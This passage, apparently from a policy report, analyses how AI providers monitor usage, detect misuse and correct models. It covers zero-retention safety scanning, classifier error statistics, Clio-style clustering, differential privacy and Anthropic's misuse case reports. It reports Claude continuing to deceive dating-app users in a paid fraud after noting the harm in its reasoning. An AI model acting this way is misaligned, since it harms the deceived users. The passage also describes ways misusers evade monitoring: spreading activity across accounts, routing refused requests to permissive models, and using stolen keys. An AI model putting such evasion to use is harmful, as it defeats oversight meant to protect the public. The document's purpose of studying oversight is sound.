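The design protects confidentiality well but leaves several gaps in monitoring. Anthropic depends on the customer's account of what happened, which is a weakness if the person misusing the model works in the security team that receives the alert. Anthropic did not disclose the length of the rolling window when it announced the system. Help Net Security notes that the length affects what an attacker could hide by spreading activity out, and that Anthropic has not argued that detection requires 30 days in particular.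 Some features also fall outside the arrangement, and their data follow separate storage rules. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. The model's provider therefore knows even less about how people use the model, but the cloud company monitors that use and knows a lot about its customers' accounts.

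The most important limitation for finding large-scale problems is that the system divides up the pool of records. If the 2,000 deployers in the earlier example each kept their own records, each store would gain an average of only one case of the defect every two months. In its announcement, Anthropic describes comparing activity across sessions and accounts, but does not say whether the software can match patterns between different customers' stores. To recover the advantage of pooling, the software would have to do this, or at least add up counts across stores with one of the privacy-preserving methods of analysis. A second limitation is that the software looks for serious misuse. A misread decimal comma matches none of the patterns that Anthropic lists, so the system would probably miss the error however many invoices were affected.

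### OpenAI's and Google's terms

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. An OpenAI manager quoted by Axios gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the conversations on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

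OpenAI's system differs from Anthropic's mainly in what the provider receives. OpenAI gets a signal with the category and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and may share the conversation if it wants to appeal. OpenAI can therefore act even if a customer ignores the alert, but it may have to decide without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's system leaves the investigation to the customer, which has the evidence but may have a reason to downplay the problem.

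Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, considers OpenAI's approach feasible but hard to verify. Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping some information, and that zero data retention only shifts investigation to the customer. Both companies promise that their employees cannot read the conversations, but the software that searches for misuse still has to process the text, so a customer must trust the software and the controls around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not public. OpenAI planned to publish them in September, when it would begin the rollout.

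US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps images that its software flags as such and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention.

Google both develops its own models and hosts Anthropic's. It holds the data and runs the safeguards for the version of Claude that it manages. Its 2025 terms for its own Gemini models differed by product. Google kept prompts and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse. Business customers of its cloud service Vertex AI could apply for an exemption from such logging, but if they connected a model to Google Search, Google stored the prompts for 30 days. In the consumer app, Google could keep conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

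Under all three companies' terms, business customers can get more privacy than consumers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's zero-retention arrangements don't cover ordinary consumer plans. Banks negotiated for months over who could read their conversations. Consumers have to accept the standard terms, even when they discuss an illness or a marriage with a chatbot.

### The privacy objection

Storing conversations can harm people even if the provider behaves well. A lawyer's prompts may contain a client's secrets, and a programmer's may contain a company's most valuable code. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, sexuality, debts and fears, sometimes because they don't want to tell another person. If they know that the company stores what they write and that a reviewer may read it, some will stop asking, including people who need help. Others whom they mention, such as a patient or a partner,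 never agreed to have their information stored. Almost everyone affected is innocent. If 1 conversation in 100,000 involved serious misuse, the provider would store 99,999 others for every one that did.

Data-protection law reflects these concerns. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. It gives health data extra protection. GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets as such, and allows storage that has a legal basis and suitable safeguards, so CX Today's general claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR is wrong. But a provider would have to justify keeping everything for 30 days, and possible usefulness for safety is a weak justification if a shorter period or a sample would do. Separate legal limits on general monitoring may also apply.

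Stored data can also be used for purposes that the provider never intended. In the copyright case *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the newspaper argued that users' conversations might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers, even where users had deleted their chats or privacy law required deletion. A district judge upheld the order over OpenAI's objection. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order too.

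The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. This is the best evidence that not storing data protects privacy better than promises about stored data do. A provider can limit its employees' access and promise in good faith to delete data after 30 days, but it cannot guarantee that a court won't order it to keep the data or that a hacker won't steal it.

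One reply is that monitoring protects customers as well as other people. If someone steals a bank's access key, the bank wants to know, and Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without watching traffic. This argument is persuasive for businesses that can choose the arrangement and review the alerts themselves, but less so for individuals whose only alternative is to stop using the product.

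Storing the data with the customer addresses more of the objection. A court order against the provider would no longer reach millions of conversations at once, and a thief would have to break into many separate stores. But courts can also order customers to hand over data, and a customer that previously stored nothing would now have 30 days of transcripts. This arrangement also does little for end users who don't want the customer to keep their conversations.

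This objection, like the one about power over lawful uses, applies less strongly to a duty to find defects than to a duty to police users. A provider could find defects by taking a random sample of conversations, removing identifying details and deleting the text after checking it. A duty to find every coordinated operation would push providers towards storing nearly everything.

### Models that anyone can download

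None of these arrangements applies to an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send reports. The software that runs them could, but users can choose different software or disconnect the computer from the internet. A licence can require users to report serious problems, but the provider cannot enforce this against people it doesn't know about. It also cannot close their accounts or withdraw their copies.

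This matters more now that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a gap of six to seven months. If these gaps persist, monitoring how people use a closed model's dangerous new ability gives society a few months' head start before others can use a similar ability unmonitored. Benchmarks may not reflect practical ability exactly, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but an attacker willing to wait for a comparable open-weight model can still avoid the monitoring of closed models.

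Because the hardware needed to run an open-weight model is expensive, many businesses rent access from a host, which can see about as much as a provider sees through its own API. The host could count errors, look for linked accounts and report what it finds to the model's developer. But it may have promised its customers zero data retention, and misusers can move to a host that checks less.

Intermediaries that pass requests to several hosts can see a broader range of use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that passed through one such company, OpenRouter. About half of the traffic to open-weight models was role-play, which few people would have guessed from providers' descriptions of their models. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, and the data exclude models that people run themselves.

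Model repositories, the websites where people download weights, can show how often people download a model and which modified versions others have uploaded. Their operators can remove a version built for abuse, but not the copies already downloaded. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one download may serve a million people and an automated system may download the same file every day without anyone using it.

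Researchers can also study conversations that people have agreed to publish. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, many of them open-weight, collected on a free public website that told visitors their conversations might be published. Researchers can use such a collection to show that a fault exists and to find examples for diagnosing it, but not to estimate how common the fault is elsewhere, because people with confidential work or criminal plans have good reason to avoid the site.

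## How large-scale problems are detected in usage data

Companies that hold usage data can use it to catch individual cases, such as a chat in which someone plans a fraud, and to estimate prevalence, the share of conversations or users affected by a problem. A provider has to catch cases before it can close an account or warn a deployer. It needs to know the prevalence to decide how urgent a repair is and to check afterwards whether the repair worked. A detector can find most cases of a rare problem and still not provide a usable estimate of how common the problem is.

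### Classifiers and rare events

Providers search large volumes of text with classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories such as "possible fraud" and "no concern". To build one, a developer can train a small model on examples that people have labelled, or give a language model a written policy and ask whether a conversation breaks it. Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold for flagging a conversation. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Some classifiers run as the model answers and can block the reply, while others search stored conversations later.

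A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years' work for one person.

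A second detector can recheck what the first one has flagged. It has far fewer conversations to read, so the provider can afford a larger and slower model. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the second detector changes the picture considerably:

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | – |
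| After the first detector | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second detector | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

One person could review the remaining flags in about two months. In exchange, the provider misses 145 harmful conversations instead of 50.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, which is optimistic. If the second detector also flags 10% of the harmless conversations flagged by the first, reviewers receive about 10,000 false alarms, and only 8% of the flags are right. Kim and colleagues found that language models often agree when they are wrong, so two language models reading the same text may not make independent errors. A provider can make shared errors less likely by giving the second detector different information, such as the account's history.

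Real classifiers make systematic errors. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a sample was, from 1 to 5, and compared these ratings with the classifiers' flags for groups of similar conversations. The two generally agreed (the correlation was 0.71), but the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers with security-related questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. They also missed some conversations in a group of role-plays with sensitive themes, of which they flagged only 31%.

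This check depends on Claude's ratings being accurate. On 200 conversations that people also rated, the correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.84, which is good, but Claude and the classifiers could still share blind spots. Classifiers also miss any problems in traffic they don't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months.

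### Accounts, investigators and user reports

A weak detector becomes much more useful when analysts add up its flags by account. If the 100 million conversations came from 500,000 accounts with 200 conversations each, an innocent account would receive 0.2 false flags on average. If the detector's errors were independent, such an account would almost certainly never reach ten. If just 20 accounts had produced all 1,000 harmful conversations, each would receive about 48 flags and stand out. But if 1,000 accounts had produced one each, adding up the flags would not help. People who misuse a model deliberately often spread their activity across accounts.

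Flags on the same account are probably not independent either, because people return to the same subjects. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, a player with 200 of them will receive about 20 flags. A high count therefore justifies reviewing an account more closely, but not closing it.

Analysts can also compare accounts with one another. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checked them one at a time had no violation to flag.

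Human investigators then decide what a pattern means. They can check whether a suspicious account belongs to a security company, or whether forty similar requests came from a school class doing the same exercise. Tamkin and colleagues report that a small number of authorised Anthropic employees reviewed suspicious groups of conversations, and that the company did not act against accounts automatically based on such a group alone. Review is slow, exposes reviewers to distressing material and reduces users' privacy somewhat. Reviewers who know that software has flagged a conversation may also be inclined to see harm in it. A provider can measure this tendency by mixing in unflagged conversations without telling reviewers which ones were flagged.

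Reports from users and deployers can reveal problems that no classifier was built to detect. For example, a bookkeeper who notices that a model misread a decimal comma can report both the error and the correct amount. But many affected people never report anything. A rejected job applicant may not know that a model was involved, and someone whose chatbot always agrees with them may be happy with it.

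The number of reports is also a poor guide to how common a fault is, a problem medicines regulators know well. If one in twenty affected people reports a fault, 50 reports represent 1,000 cases. If a newspaper article then raises that share to one in five, the same 1,000 cases produce 200 reports.

### Estimating how common a problem is

The most direct way to estimate prevalence is to read a random sample. If a problem occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain no case is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a sample of about 3/p conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. For a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the sample would need to be about 300,000. If reviewers find no cases in a sample of that size, they can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 1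 in 100,000, but there could still be up to 1,000 cases among 100 million conversations.

A single case shows that a problem exists but isn't enough to estimate reliably how common it is. If the problem occurs in about one in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would need roughly 100 cases, and therefore 10 million conversations, to estimate its prevalence to within about 20% either way.

Checking a repair also takes a large sample. Suppose a provider thinks it has halved the rate of a fault that used to occur once in 20,000 conversations. If it reads 200,000 conversations from before the repair and 200,000 from after, it can expect to find about ten cases and then five, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a million conversations in each sample, it can expect about 50 and then 25, which would be hard to explain by chance.

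People cannot read that many conversations, so analysts run a classifier and correct the result for its errors. The flag rate (the share of conversations that the classifier flags) has two parts: p × sensitivity from the harmful conversations and (1 − p) × false positive rate from the harmless ones. Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

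Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the example above, the first detector flags 100,949 of 100 million conversations, a flag rate of 0.100949%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.000949%, and dividing by 94.9% gives 0.001%, which is the true prevalence of 1 in 100,000.

However, the result depends on knowing the false positive rate almost perfectly. An error of 1% of its value is enough to ruin the estimate:

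| False positive rate that the analyst assumes | Estimated number of harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.099% | 2,054 |
| 0.100% (correct) | 1,000 |
| 0.101% | −54 |

The estimate is fragile because false flags outnumber true ones by about 100 to 1, so a 1% error in the number of false flags is about as large as the entire number of true ones. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% with a typical error of 1% of its value, reviewers would have to check about 10 million harmless conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also concludes that when content rarely breaks the rules, most of the checking effort has to go into harmless items. The false positive rate can also change whenever people start using the model for something new.

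It is better to correct a count for errors only where true cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this when it searched police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. Only about one in a thousand reports was a true case, so false positives across all the reports would have outnumbered true cases and made the corrected count meaningless. The study therefore corrected for errors within a preselected group of reports, 78% of which were true cases.

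A provider could also have people review all 1,855 conversations that both detectors flagged. They would find 855 harmful ones, and dividing 855 by the detectors' combined sensitivity of 85.5% gives an estimated total of 1,000. This method requires the sensitivity but not the false positive rate. If the detectors together caught only half of the harmful conversations, the true total would be 1,710.

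Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the missed cases. In the example, 145 harmful conversations remain among nearly 100 million unflagged ones, or about 1 in 690,000. By the 3/p rule, reviewers would have to read over two million unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Providers therefore tend to measure sensitivity on test cases, which resemble the kinds of harm they already know about.

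*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the model flagged nothing, but people confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the true figure.

Uncorrected counts can mislead even when a problem is fairly common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. A correction based on human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

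The number of accounts a company bans does not measure what share of its users break the rules or how many of them it misses. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That number would rise if more people misused Claude, but also if the company gained users, tightened its rules or searched harder for violations.

### Finding problems that nobody has named

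A classifier detects only what it was designed to detect. To discover unexpected uses and problems, analysts can summarise conversations and group similar ones. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied existing techniques for grouping and summarising text to chatbot conversations. Google's researchers later built on Clio.

Clio first extracts attributes called "facets" from each conversation. A simple program can count the messages, while a language model describes facets such as the task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Clio then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of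 its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

Next, a language model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and short description for the cluster. Clio then arranges the clusters, which may number in the thousands, in a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones. Analysts explore the results on a map, where they can colour the clusters by language, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused. At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 100 million would have cost roughly $49,000.

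For general research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes cluster descriptions that contain private information. Anthropic did not use these two protections in safety investigations, because it needed to trace harmful activity to particular accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and had people check its work on real ones:

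| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 19,476 artificial conversations on ordinary topics | 94% in the right category (5% by random guessing) |
| 19,488 artificial conversations on concerning topics | 84% in the right category |
| Ordinary topics in each of 15 languages | Between 93% (Georgian) and 95% (English) |
| Summaries of 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| 5,904 assignments of real conversations to clusters | About 3% did not clearly belong |

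These are good results for sorting conversations by topic. They are weaker evidence that Clio can discover something new, because the researchers gave it the correct top-level categories and measured how well it sorted conversations into them. When Clio generated its own categories, the researchers inspected the results by eye and found most of them sensible. The artificial conversations were also probably less varied than real ones, since Claude wrote them.

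Clustering by topic is better at finding unexpected uses than unexpected faults such as the decimal-comma error. If the error occurs once in 20,000 conversations, a sample of one million contains about 50 cases. Clio would put them in clusters about invoices, recipes and medicines, where they would be hard to notice among thousands of conversations without the error. A facet that recorded whether the user had corrected a number would group them, but somebody would have to think of it first. A broader question, such as what the user was dissatisfied with, might reveal the error even if nobody suspected it, as long as users complained in the conversation.

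Clio is also unsuited to very rare events. Tamkin and colleagues write that it cannot identify a single case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Clio's successor and its pitfalls

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026, it let three outside research groups design their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations, without seeing the conversations. One of these, Stanford's *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), examined, among other things, how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude. More than half of the conversations involved work that affected other people or was hard to undo, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*.

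The pilot showed how much such figures depend on the wording of a question. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one set of results from the University of Oxford's study because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had distorted the descriptions.

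Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if a question requires Claude to make a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even without evidence. In a hypothetical example, Claude infers from a user's request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation, nearly every conversation will end up in a cluster that describes a problem. Researchers can avoid this by allowing the answer "nothing notable".

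The labels also make problems sound worse than they are. The instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to name an issue even when it is minor. A correct answer without hedging may appear under "overconfidence", and ordinary legal guidance under "uncredentialed legal advice". Investigators can still use the clusters as leads, because they can discard the false ones, but the clusters are unsuitable for measuring how often harm occurs.

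Cluster sizes are also unreliable because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A cluster that seems to double from one month to the next may only have taken in conversations that would earlier have gone into a neighbouring cluster. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each goes into one cluster. Anthropic therefore recommends that researchers measure prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and use clusters to understand what each category contains. It also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to topics. They don't support claims about how Claude behaved or how users felt, the judgements that matter most for finding sycophancy or emotional dependence.

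### Differential privacy

Clio relies on several informal layers of privacy protection. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that such layers can fail. They ran their own copy of Clio and extracted invented patients' medical details from it. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its real system. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not adequately rule out their attack, and they want a formal privacy guarantee.

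Differential privacy is such a guarantee. Its idea is that the published results should be almost equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data, so that nobody can learn much about that record from them. Formally, let M be a method of analysis that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single conversation. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

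Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which it fails. When δ is zero, including a conversation can make a result at most 10.5% more likely if ε is 0.1, but up to 148 times as likely if ε is 5, which is weak protection. If a company publishes several results from the same data, their epsilons add up, so analysts speak of a privacy budget.

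The usual method is to add random noise. For a simple count, the noise is typically about 1.4/ε in either direction, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. Noise of that size barely changes a count of 50,000, but it can hide a count of five.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google, applies this idea to summaries of chatbot conversations. It adds noise when placing the cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster, and it drops clusters that appear too small. It then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and adds noise to the keyword counts. The language model that writes the final description sees only the most frequent keywords, so it has no private text to reveal even if it fails to follow an instruction to protect privacy.

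The researchers compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones. The total epsilons below are the sums of the budgets for each step:

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics that the private summaries covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
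| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters also fell, from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest. A language model rated Urania's remaining summaries better than the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of cases, although it gave both very low marks when it scored them separately. The loss is therefore mainly in coverage, and small topics, which matter most to someone looking for a rare fault, are the most likely to disappear.

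Google has used Urania when it needed only broad patterns. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini. No researcher looked at an image or a prompt, and the total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. The study could describe what people made, from logos to floor plans, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories.

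Newer methods lose less detail if analysts know what they want to ask. In *SHIP*, a system from Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), analysts write their questions first. The software works out which attributes the questions require, sorts the conversations by them and releases an artificial table with similar overall statistics. With an ε of 1, a language model correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a set of real conversations using SHIP's table, compared with 6% using Urania's summaries. The test suits SHIP, since Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP also loses categories too rare to pass the privacy threshold, and it fills the gaps with categories that a language model predicts. This can restore a rare problem that somebody could have predicted, but probably not a surprising one.

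Differential privacy works much better for counting a fault that analysts have already identified. It could even restore some of the advantage of pooling when each customer stores its own conversations. Suppose each of the 2,000 deployers counts its cases of the decimal-comma error each month and adds noise with an ε of 1 before sending the number to the provider. A single deployer's noisy count would reveal almost nothing, since the true count averages half a case. But positive and negative errors largely cancel out across deployers, so the noise in the total would typically be only about 60, and the 1,000 real cases would stand out. The deployers would still need a detector that produces few false positives.

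Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. Someone who has discussed the same illness in 100 conversations gets much weaker protection, because the effects of those conversations can add up. The guarantee also does not protect the original conversations, which the provider still has to store and process.

### Languages, context and cause

Differences in a classifier's error rates between languages can produce false signs of a problem or hide a real one. If the false positive rate is 0.1% in English and 0.3% in Georgian, a rare problem will appear three times as common among Georgian speakers even if it is equally common in both groups. Clio's similar results in 15 languages are encouraging, but the test covered only the topics of artificial conversations, so it provides little evidence about slang, sarcasm or other languages. Tamkin and colleagues also found that Anthropic's classifiers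 often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation of it. A provider therefore has to measure error rates separately for each major language, which multiplies the number of conversations that people have to check.

Conversations often lack the context needed to interpret them. A nurse, a crime writer and a would-be poisoner may all ask which dose of a drug is dangerous. Better classifiers can use more of the conversation, but they can't recover context that it doesn't contain. If that context is available elsewhere, such as in a deployer's description of its product, the provider can give it to the classifier. Otherwise, some cases will remain ambiguous even to a careful human reader.

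Causes are also harder to identify from usage data than correlations. In the Anthropic pilot, the Oxford researchers found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. Warm answers may have cheered people up, cheerful people may have drawn warmer answers, or the subject may have affected both. Similarly, if complaints about wrong amounts rise in the month after a model update, the update may be the cause, or businesses may have sent more invoices at the end of the tax year.

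A host can often settle by experiment whether an update changed the error rate, because it controls which version answers each request. It can send a random half of the requests to the old version and the other half to the new one. The tax year then affects both halves equally, so a clear difference in the error rate points to the update. Slow effects on a population, such as those of sycophancy, are harder to test this way, because the host would have to keep the same users on the same version for months.

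## What providers have found, missed and fixed

### Means of correction

A provider that controls access to its model can correct a problem in several ways, which differ in how fast they work and how many innocent users they affect. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort them into five classes: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing abilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. In practice, a provider chooses among measures like these:

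| Measure | What the provider does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Closes the accounts of people who misuse the model | They can open new accounts or switch to another model |
| Restricted access | Limits the number of requests or admits only approved customers | Lawful users lose access too |
| New filter | Blocks certain requests or answers | It blocks some harmless ones, and people learn to get round it |
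| Changed standing instructions | Edits the text that tells the model how to behave | The underlying fault remains |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Retraining | Trains the model to behave differently | It takes time and can introduce new faults |
| Warning to deployers | Tells businesses about the fault and how to avoid it | It helps only if they act on it |
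| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the market | Products that depend on it stop working |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the threat, such as using filters for dangerous biological designs and request limits to slow the mass production of misinformation. They also warn that retraining may steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

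Their framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Much of the work comes before anything goes wrong, when the provider has to decide who can order a correction, what will trigger it and which customers cannot safely lose access. Some corrections should start automatically, because an automated system can fail before managers have time to meet, but others need human judgement because no preset trigger covers every problem.

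In one invented scenario, a company raises the number of requests that users can make per hour, which unexpectedly makes autonomous agents practical. The company then learns from press reports that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying the people responsible.

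### Products that depend on a model

Sudden corrections are disruptive because deployers build their products around the way a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown could break those products, drive customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for many businesses to depend on either.

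Even a successful repair can cause damage. Suppose an invoicing company noticed the decimal-comma error before the provider did, and wrote software that divides suspiciously large amounts by ten. When the provider repairs the model, that software may turn correct amounts of 25 into 2.5. To avoid such surprises, providers often let deployers keep using a fixed version of a model, identified by its date. But deployers that stay on the old version don't receive the repair, so the provider has to repair several versions or force customers to move.

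O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers write contracts that reserve the right to correct their models, and agree with deployers in advance on a fallback, such as an older model or human staff. The fallback only helps if the deployer has tested it. End users can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

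A provider can't enforce most of these measures once it has released a model's weights. It can still publish a repaired version and warn deployers about the old one. That may be enough when a model misreads decimal commas, because an invoicing company wants the repair. But it does little against misuse, because a fraudster has no reason to switch from a version that answers his requests to one that refuses them.

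### Misuse operations on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from espionage to weapons design, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a fraud made up of conversations that looked harmless. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although Claude was playing about three in four of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep messaging. The studio also hired real people for tasks such as video calls, to make the apps more convincing.

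The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Other companies' models edited the profile pictures and gave the hired workers suggested replies, so no provider could see the whole operation in its own logs. Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to the apps.

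It gives more detail on nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations, and tips led it to the other two. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian mercenaries, reported a Russian operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI shared a lead about fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

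A model provider may notice an influence operation earlier than a social media company, because it can see people planning a campaign and writing the posts. But Anthropic cannot see what happens to the text after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public sources to find out whether anyone read it. In one case, it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising company. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles attracted little attention.

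Anthropic rarely discloses both when an operation began and when the company closed the accounts, so outsiders usually can't calculate how long detection took. Some details suggest it took weeks or months. One activist hacker worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the traffic look like the customers' own. A former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write articles, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the company acted at least two months after the vote.

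Bans often interrupted an operation without ending it. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator later changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

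Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning and train its own models on it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local computers with other models, so closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

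Filters sometimes limited how much help people got. A researcher working on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. Filters also protected Claude Fable from another Chinese developer, Zhipu, which gave up trying to extract the model's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model.

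These cases are a poor guide to misuse in general. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and states that they "aren't typical misuse". It has also published a broader analysis of hacking, based on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That set is less selective but still contains only people the company caught. The 2026 report also supports policies that Anthropic favours, such as retaining customers' data.

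After the report appeared, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeat claims from Anthropic that nobody can verify. The complaint is only partly fair, because outsiders have independently described some of the same activity. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft reported attacks through hotel Wi-Fi that match one of Anthropic's espionage cases. Such reports can confirm that an operation existed, but not that Anthropic stopped it or how many others it missed.

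### The flattering GPT-4o update

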